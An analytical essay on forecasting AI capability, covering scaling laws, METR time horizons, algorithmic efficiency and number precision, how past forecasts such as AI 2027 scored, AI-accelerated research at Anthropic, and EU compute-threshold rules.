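A single test can track progress only for a while, because early models all score near the bottom and later ones all score near the top. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combined the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum, with a positive weight on every test, captured almost 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 percent.

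Within a family of models that share a training recipe, this general score S rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

S = θ·log₁₀C + ν

The families share the scale but have different values of θ and ν, so Ruan and colleagues could express any model's ability as the computation a reference family would need to match it. The relative efficiency of two families can change with the amount of computation. By their fitted lines, Meta's Llama and Llama 2 families are equally efficient at 10^23 operations, but at 10^24 Llama 2 needs only about half as much computation as Llama for the same score.

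This method needs nearly every model to have a score on every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, removed that requirement by giving each model a capability q and each test a difficulty d and a slope a:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(q − d)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. On a test with a slope of 2, a model 0.55 units more capable scores 75 percent. Two models that share no test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and set zero at the difficulty of Winogrande, a common-sense test. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

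The fit uses no information about dates or computation, yet the best models' capability rose roughly linearly with time, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the line gives about 4.4 units in October 2028. To make that number meaningful, Ho and colleagues related their scale to the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time:

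horizon in minutes = e^(3.69q − 4.58)

The fit is fairly close (R² = 0.85), and the team converts its 2028 forecast into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, since the formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks. Uncertainty in the yearly trend alone would produce a range about this wide. Over three years, the difference between 0.45 and 0.67 units a year adds up to 0.66 units, which the formula converts to a factor of 11. Errors in the formula or a change in the trend would add to the uncertainty.

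### Time horizon and training computation

A trend in time gives no hint of what happens if developers stop adding computation so quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, addressed this with a model in which computation acts twice. More training computation lengthens the horizon directly, and more computation for experiments leads to better algorithms, which lengthen it further. In the long run this gives

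growth of horizon = s·(1 + r)·growth of computation

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1 percent, and r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when experimental compute grows by 1 percent. If s and r are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check that s is constant, the team used 30 data points from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models share their algorithms but differ in computation. They estimated the horizons from other test scores and, for Llama, also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope fitted the data well (R² = 0.906), but the trend levelled off for the largest models.

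Part of the levelling may come from how Meta trained its models. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) on the same text of about 15 trillion tokens, so the smallest had far more text per parameter than is compute-optimal. Whitfill and colleagues estimated each model's loss with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, then replaced the model's actual training compute with the smallest amount that could reach that loss. With the refitted constants from earlier sections, this lowers the 8-billion-parameter model's compute from 7.2 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^23 operations and barely changes the largest model's, so the ratio between them grows from about 50 to about 260. After the adjustment, R² rose to 0.949 and s was about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

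The capability scale allows a second estimate of s. Within three Llama families, Ho's team found that capability rises by k = 0.168 units for each unit of ln C. Multiplying k by 3.69 gives s = 0.62, so ten times as much compute would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 4.2. This estimate differs from Whitfill's mainly because of the choice of family. Llama 3.1 alone has k = 0.12, which gives s = 0.44, almost the same as Whitfill's.

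For the forecast, the team used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. If s falls with scale, as the levelling suggests it might, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

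The proportional link between the two growth rates is more an assumption than a finding. Computation and horizon have both grown exponentially since 2018, but so have many other things, such as spending on AI, and the time series alone cannot identify the cause. The model also treats computation for experiments as the only limit on algorithmic progress, which rules out AI systems speeding up the research without more computation. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computation would still cut the horizon's growth by about 45 percent.

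### Efficiency as a residual

The best models have improved faster than growth in their training compute can explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that analysts attribute the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data, and multiply training compute by that gain to get effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that measured inputs don't explain. Any error in the measured inputs therefore also becomes part of the estimated gain.

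Ho's team calculated how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls, using the equation q = k·ln C + b, where q is capability, C is computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k = 0.168, this means the computation needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The factor depends heavily on k, and ranges from 4 with the value from Llama 2 to 20 with the value from Llama 3.1.

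Epoch AI found published estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency ranging from 1.1 to 300 times. The Epoch author's best guess is 10 times, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Simple comparisons between models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month, it would compound to 244 million times in a year.

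Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate general progress from differences between companies. They related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to computation, release period and developer. Shared progress reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over that period. The most efficient developer needed about 61 times less computation than small developers. Even within one company, and after adjusting for release date, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. At the frontier, computation still accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance, because it had grown almost 5,000-fold.

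### Where the number format disappears

None of these studies includes a term for precision. Mertens and colleagues calculate computation as 6ND, which is the same for a 4-bit run and a 16-bit run. Whitfill's team converted OpenAI's spending into operations, which they say involves guesswork about chips, their prices and how fully the company used them. They also assumed that operations per dollar will keep improving at the past rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the recent improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year, but the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which can multiply in 4 bits.

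Suppose a developer spends the same sum on each of two training runs, with the same algorithms and data. The first uses 16-bit precision and performs 10^25 operations. The second uses 4-bit precision and runs twice as fast, like the fastest recipes in Hu's comparison, so it performs 2 × 10^25. If each 4-bit operation contributes 0.7 times as much as a 16-bit one, the second run would match a 16-bit run of 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Three analysts who estimate computation differently would give different explanations for the improvement.

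| Basis of the estimate | Recorded growth in computation | Recorded growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent, at 16-bit prices | 1 | 1.4 |
| Parameters and tokens (6ND) | 2 | 0.7 |
| Chip time, at the peak 4-bit speed | 4 | 0.35 |

The developer's algorithms have not changed, yet one analyst records progress and two record decline. (Some would count the new format itself as an algorithm. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* lists mixed-precision training among DeepSeek's algorithmic improvements.) Effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 in every row, so the disagreement affects only forecasts that project compute and algorithms separately, not those that extend the total. In a compute slowdown, for instance, the first analyst would expect the gain of 1.4 to recur every year, although a developer can move from 16 bits to 4 only once.

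This effect is too small to detect in the scores. On Ho's scale, a factor of 1.4 in effective compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln 1.4, or 0.06 units, which the frontier gains in about five weeks. The factor is also far smaller than the 41-fold spread within single companies. Researchers can use observational data to test a forecast that includes low-precision training, but not to measure the precision penalty.

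### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A single figure for efficiency assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of computation in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They define the gain f(C) so that the new algorithm needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−γ₁) under the old algorithm and as C^(−γ₂) under the new one, setting the two losses equal gives

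f(C) ∝ C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂)

The gain from a new algorithm is constant if its scaling exponent equals the old algorithm's, but it grows with compute if the new algorithm's curve is steeper, even if nobody invents anything further.

Most of the changes tested gave small, constant gains, usually below a factor of 2. Combined, they gave a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains. Replacing LSTMs, an older network design that processes text one token after another, with transformers gave a larger gain that rose from a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target to 29 at a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers is worth a factor of 352. Moving from Kaplan's split of the compute budget to Hoffmann's contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together,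 these gains come to about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale 88 percent of that comes from the two changes whose benefit depends on the amount of computation.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

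The large estimates depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in question. Gundlach's team acknowledges that better tuning might improve how LSTMs scale, and it ran no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI suspects caused much of the progress. There is stronger evidence that gains depend on scale than for how large those gains are. Ruan's lines for Llama and Llama 2, which are full-sized models, also diverge as computation increases.

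Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how far gains that grow with scale distort the efficiency figures that companies might use. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. A company that tested it only on small models would see almost none of the benefit. A company can also make the opposite error and credit its researchers with a gain that came from scaling up. Suppose it trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model. The new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead ran them on the 2025 budget, it might find that the old algorithms would need only 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, a gain of 2.5.

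The lower figure is the right one for predicting progress if computation stays constant. Davidson expects the difference to be small, because he guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, before computation has grown much. As a rough check, the growth rates in Gundlach's paper, a gain of 63 percent a year with budgets growing 4.1-fold, mean that f rises roughly as C^0.35. Tripling the computation inflates the measured gain about 1.5-fold, and a thousandfold increase inflates it 11-fold. Davidson's argument is therefore plausible for annual comparisons inside a company, but not for historical estimates that span a decade.

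Slower growth in computation might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and that under a fixed budget they might find ones that make better use of small runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating on fixed hardware and found that this depended heavily on how fast efficiency grew. Research kept accelerating in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

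The gain from low precision can also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction. Under Chen's law, a 4-bit run wastes a larger share of its computation as compute budgets grow. If 4-bit training is twice as fast, its net gain falls from a factor of 1.49 at 10^22 operations to 1.32 at 10^24, so a small test would overstate the format's benefit in a large run.

### The missing records

Better statistics cannot make up for figures companies do not publish. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 systems up to August 2026.

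| | Systems | With a training compute estimate | With a METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven systems in the audit have both a compute estimate and a capability score. The audit covers only a sample of systems, but the gaps follow a clear pattern because developers of closed models have largely stopped disclosing enough to estimate their training compute. Every closed system from 2026 in the audit lacks an estimate. A curve fitted to the remaining systems therefore describes older models and more open companies, and may not hold for the newest models. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the usual growth of five times a year, a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations should have followed within twelve months. It is unclear from public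 information whether no one trained such a model or someone did without disclosing it.

The capability data also have gaps. Costa traced 73 percent of the quantitative results in the audit to METR's time-horizon programme, so an error in its methods would affect most of those results at once. METR has also revised its tasks. For seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Costa proposes that forecasts report the exact model, the tools it had and the computation allowed per test. This list omits the number format used to train or run the model.

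### What happens after pretraining

The scaling laws in earlier sections predict the loss from pretraining. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Many of these "reasoning" models also write out long chains of intermediate steps, so their scores depend on how much computation they use when answering. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scores 2.16 on Ho's scale, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, a much larger model without this training.

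The trend over time also changed. According to Epoch AI, its capability index, a rescaled version of Ho's measure, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch estimates a single growth rate for training computation, five times a year, for the whole period since 2020. A curve fitted to capability and computation before September 2024 would therefore have predicted too little progress afterwards. Gundlach's team cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. With k = 0.168, that is 0.39 units, or about eight months of the frontier trend.

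No comparable public scaling law exists yet for reinforcement learning in released models, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use for it. Epoch AI concludes that none of the existing efficiency estimates fully captures post-training. A capability gain from more reinforcement learning would therefore appear in these estimates as better algorithms, just as a switch to a lower-precision number format does.

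How much capability a model loses at lower precision also depends on how much computation it uses at inference. Suppose a 16-bit model solves a programming problem in 50 percent of its attempts, and rounding it to 4 bits lowers this to 45 percent but cuts the price of each attempt to a third. The 4-bit model can then make three attempts for the price of one 16-bit attempt. If the attempts are independent and a test program can identify a correct one, it succeeds 1 − 0.55³ = 83 percent of the time. The real gain would be smaller because attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. If nothing can check the answers, the success rate stays at 45 percent.

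## How dated forecasts of AI capability have scored

Most published forecasts of AI capability do not use the loss. Forecasters take a score that has risen over time, choose a growth rate and calculate a date. These forecasts still depend on how computation affects task performance. When one misses, computation may have grown at a different rate, developers may have used it more efficiently, scores may have responded differently, or the test may have stopped working as a measure.

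### A time horizon that outran its forecast

Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) revisits her January forecast of METR's 50 percent time horizon on software tasks. The longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, so she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40.

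Within weeks, METR estimated the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test had too few tasks that were hard for the model. Only 19 took people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours and doubted that her colleagues could build enough long tasks to check it.

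METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave updated results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

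If a work week means 40 hours at 50 percent success, the horizon reached Cotra's 80th percentile about six weeks before the end of the year. That horizon is less than half her March guess, though the new tasks differ from those she had in mind.

Her January forecast missed because of the growth rate she assumed. Over the 13 months from Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026, a starting value of five hours grows to 18 hours with a doubling time of 7 months, 48 hours with 4 months, and 61 hours with 3.6 months. She had chosen a value near the slow end of this range. The forecast did not estimate computation or loss, so it cannot show whether the faster growth came from more computation or better use of it.

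Another early-2026 forecast made the same kind of error. *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at about tenfold a year and predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the figure reported in November, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

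In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might progress to superhuman ability. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, though their median dates were later. In February 2026, two of them graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario overall (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They revised this to about 75 percent in July. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75 percent in February, so the choice of weights changed the estimate as much as five months of new data did.

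In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence begins about 1.7 years after publication and takes a year. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would begin 2.6 years after publication, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome | Where the difference arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Step from loss to tasks, or computation |
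| 80 percent time horizon | Published curve | 0.66 times the predicted pace | Mostly an error in drawing the curve |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Outside the chain |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Rising from early 2025 | Behind | Starting value set too high |
| Largest training run | Growing | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5 | Growth of computation |

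The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the team's own model. However, the graph the team had shared mistakenly showed a different curve, and readers who used it would have concluded that AI was progressing far more slowly than predicted.

The cause of the SWE-bench miss is harder to determine. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated the score, predicting 88 percent by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81 percent. That suggests something about the test caused the miss, but slower growth in the largest training runs would have had the same effect. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe their uncertainty about the size of those runs as extremely wide.

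By April 2026 the group was forecasting earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

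Part of that change came from the new task suite METR had adopted in January. The difference Costa found between the old and new suites would by itself shorten a doubling time of 5.5 months to 4.6. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. On a plain exponential with a doubling time of 4 months, that makes his date about six months earlier, which is a third of the total shift. The lower requirement reflects his judgement about what a horizon means in practice, which cannot be derived from a fitted curve.

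### Forecasters who were mostly too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

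| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
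| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 researchers: about 2054 | September 2026, a Millennium Prize problem |

Todd expected more progress than most forecasters on both tests in the table, so their forecasts missed by more than his. His estimate for the mathematics problem was a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, as Cotra did. He also had not appreciated that a rise in score from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

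Ho's formula from the previous section, in which a score follows an S-shaped curve in capability, supports his view. The distance between two scores on that curve is the change in ln(score/(1 − score)). It is 0.71 from 2 to 4 percent and 0.81 from 10 to 20 percent, but only 0.20 from 10 to 12 percent. Even with a perfect forecast of capability, a forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will be far too low once the curve steepens, so this part of the error comes from converting capability into scores.

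The faster trend came from efficiency and training after pretraining. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers had focused their reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks without external tools, though it had too little earlier data to rule one out. Todd had also expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and new discoveries. He could not have predicted the size of that gap from a scaling law for loss.

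His verdict applies best to work of this kind. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. The good grade for company leaders is also generous, because it allows up to 18 months for something they promised in six.

### Benchmark hours and workplace minutes

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these successes on tests are weak evidence of how AI performs at work. He used Epoch AI's capability index to extrapolate METR's 80 percent horizon to September 2026 and got 26.7 hours. He compared this with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizon was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, so the workplace horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes.

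Much of the gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam used the benchmark estimate for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. That puts the benchmark horizon between 6 and 7 hours, still far more than 12 minutes.

The companies' own documents support the view that workplace results are uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of agent use. Naam's figures come from OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Drawing on the follow-up's results, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46 percent of the delegated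 research tasks that take people two to four hours. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but partial automation with humans still involved.

OpenAI's "few days" and Naam's 12 minutes can both be accurate because they refer to different success rates. METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. If OpenAI's data follow such a curve, with 80 percent success at 12 minutes and 46 percent at just under three hours, the 50 percent horizon is about two hours. A work week on METR's tasks is then roughly 20 times as long, a much smaller gap than 133 times. Success at work falls slowly as tasks get longer, so agents fail at some very short tasks and succeed at some very long ones.

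METR says its tasks also differ from office work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The human times come from contractors new to the project, and a company's own researcher might finish the same job much faster. A task that counts as 12 minutes inside OpenAI could therefore count as an hour or more on METR's scale. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and a 20-fold or even 133-fold gap falls within that range.

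Naam's article responds to several objections, including that some workplace tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80 percent horizon. If nobody could complete 15 percent of the delegated tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On a logistic curve where the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one, the 94 percent horizon is a quarter of the 80 percent one. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80 percent horizon.

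Short time horizons are especially hard to estimate precisely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Both of Naam's workplace figures fall in that range. If workplace tasks behave the same way, a slight change in success rate could move the estimate from a few minutes to half an hour.

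A constant gap is easy to correct for in a forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, so workplace ability would follow the benchmark a year and a half later. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. But four months is a short period, and researchers probably delegate harder tasks as they come to trust their agents, which could hide real improvement.

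The dispute is therefore about the measure and the last step of the forecast, from a test score to useful work. METR's November update moved towards Naam's position by including tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed were useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

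### Acceleration inside Anthropic

An extrapolated trend fails if its causes change, and METR has found signs that they are changing. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

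The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index's growth rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

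Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that evidence from public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, and that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models. Google found no significant acceleration, which suggests that the effect may not extend to every company.

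A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in research itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. If training computation supplies a share s of the usual growth in effective compute and keeps its pace, algorithms must improve m times as fast, where

s + (1 − s)·m = 2

With s between a third and a half, m is between 2.5 and 3. Algorithmic research needs both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, progress grows as the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of about 6 to 9. Cotra uses a wider range of 4 to 9, then settles on roughly 10 to allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

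This is a failure of the efficiency link, and few forecasters predicted it. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, underestimated the 2026 speed-up by even more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up at least that large by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

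The same finding undermines the delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast for a compute slowdown, because their model left out research done by AI. It is less clear whether the acceleration will compound. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but its evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and research also requires the judgement that models lacked in its November tests.

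Even AI's current effect on research speed is difficult to measure. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

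### Could number precision explain any of the misses?

No published evidence ties any of these misses to number precision or another hardware-dependent term. The forecasts contain no such term, and the records used to score them don't give each model's number format. METR looks for a provider with "stable, correct inference" when it tests open models, but its published procedure doesn't mention the number of bits.

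The effect would also be hard to detect. In the previous section's example, switching from 16-bit to 4-bit training raised effective compute by a factor of 1.4. Under the two estimates of how the time horizon responds to compute, this lengthens the horizon by 17 to 23 percent. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 times the lower end. With independent errors of that size, a researcher would need roughly 75 to 140 models in each format to detect the difference, even if the models were otherwise alike. Testing all the models on the same tasks would reduce the number needed, because some of the errors would cancel.

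Most of the recent misses came from models that did better than forecast, whereas a precision penalty makes models do worse. Low-precision arithmetic could have contributed to these misses by increasing effective computation, but even the earlier best case, a 2.8-fold gain, brings dates forward by only about nine months. FrontierMath scores reached Todd's forecast for 2030 more than three years early, so number format could account for only a small part of that difference.

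A format switch with a gain of 2.8 could account for more of the acceleration at Anthropic. On Ho's scale, that gain equals about four months of progress at the frontier, compared with five weeks for the gain of 1.4. A company that switched formats within a single year would therefore seem to progress 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast that year. This is below METR's central estimate of 2 but reaches the lower end of the range METR considers plausible. If METR measured computation in chips or money, the gain would appear in its figures as better research. There is no public evidence that Anthropic made such a switch, and the effect would disappear the following year.

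A failed low-precision run would leave even less public evidence. If a company lost a very large run to divergence and said nothing, outsiders would see only that its largest known model had not grown. Lifland and Kokotajlo recorded that pattern for 2025, but a decision to use the computation for reinforcement learning would look the same, and outsiders could not distinguish the two without the developer's training logs.

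## Laws and export rules that count computing operations

Regulators can demand training records that outside forecasters never see. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. Each law relies on the rough forecast that models above its threshold are the most likely to be highly capable or dangerous. None of the three laws adjusts the count for numerical precision, whereas the US export rules for AI chips do so by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits used in each operation.

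### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. This rule is in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left unchanged when it amended much of the Act in July 2026. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce these duties with fines, according to its *General FAQ*.

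The counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which require that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore counts as

6 × (1.2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

whether NVIDIA trained it in 4, 8 or 16 bits. That is about a fourteenth of the threshold. It is well above 10^23, the level at which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose, with lighter duties.

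The total must include pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples the developer throws away. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, so the practice attempts in reinforcement learning probably count too. The developer may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it distils into a smaller one. The European Commission treats everything the same developer does after the start of pretraining as part of one model's lifecycle, so rounding a finished model to 4 bits does not create a new model.

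Developers may estimate the total in either of two ways, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. They can count operations from the model's design, for which 6ND is the usual approximation, or work from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

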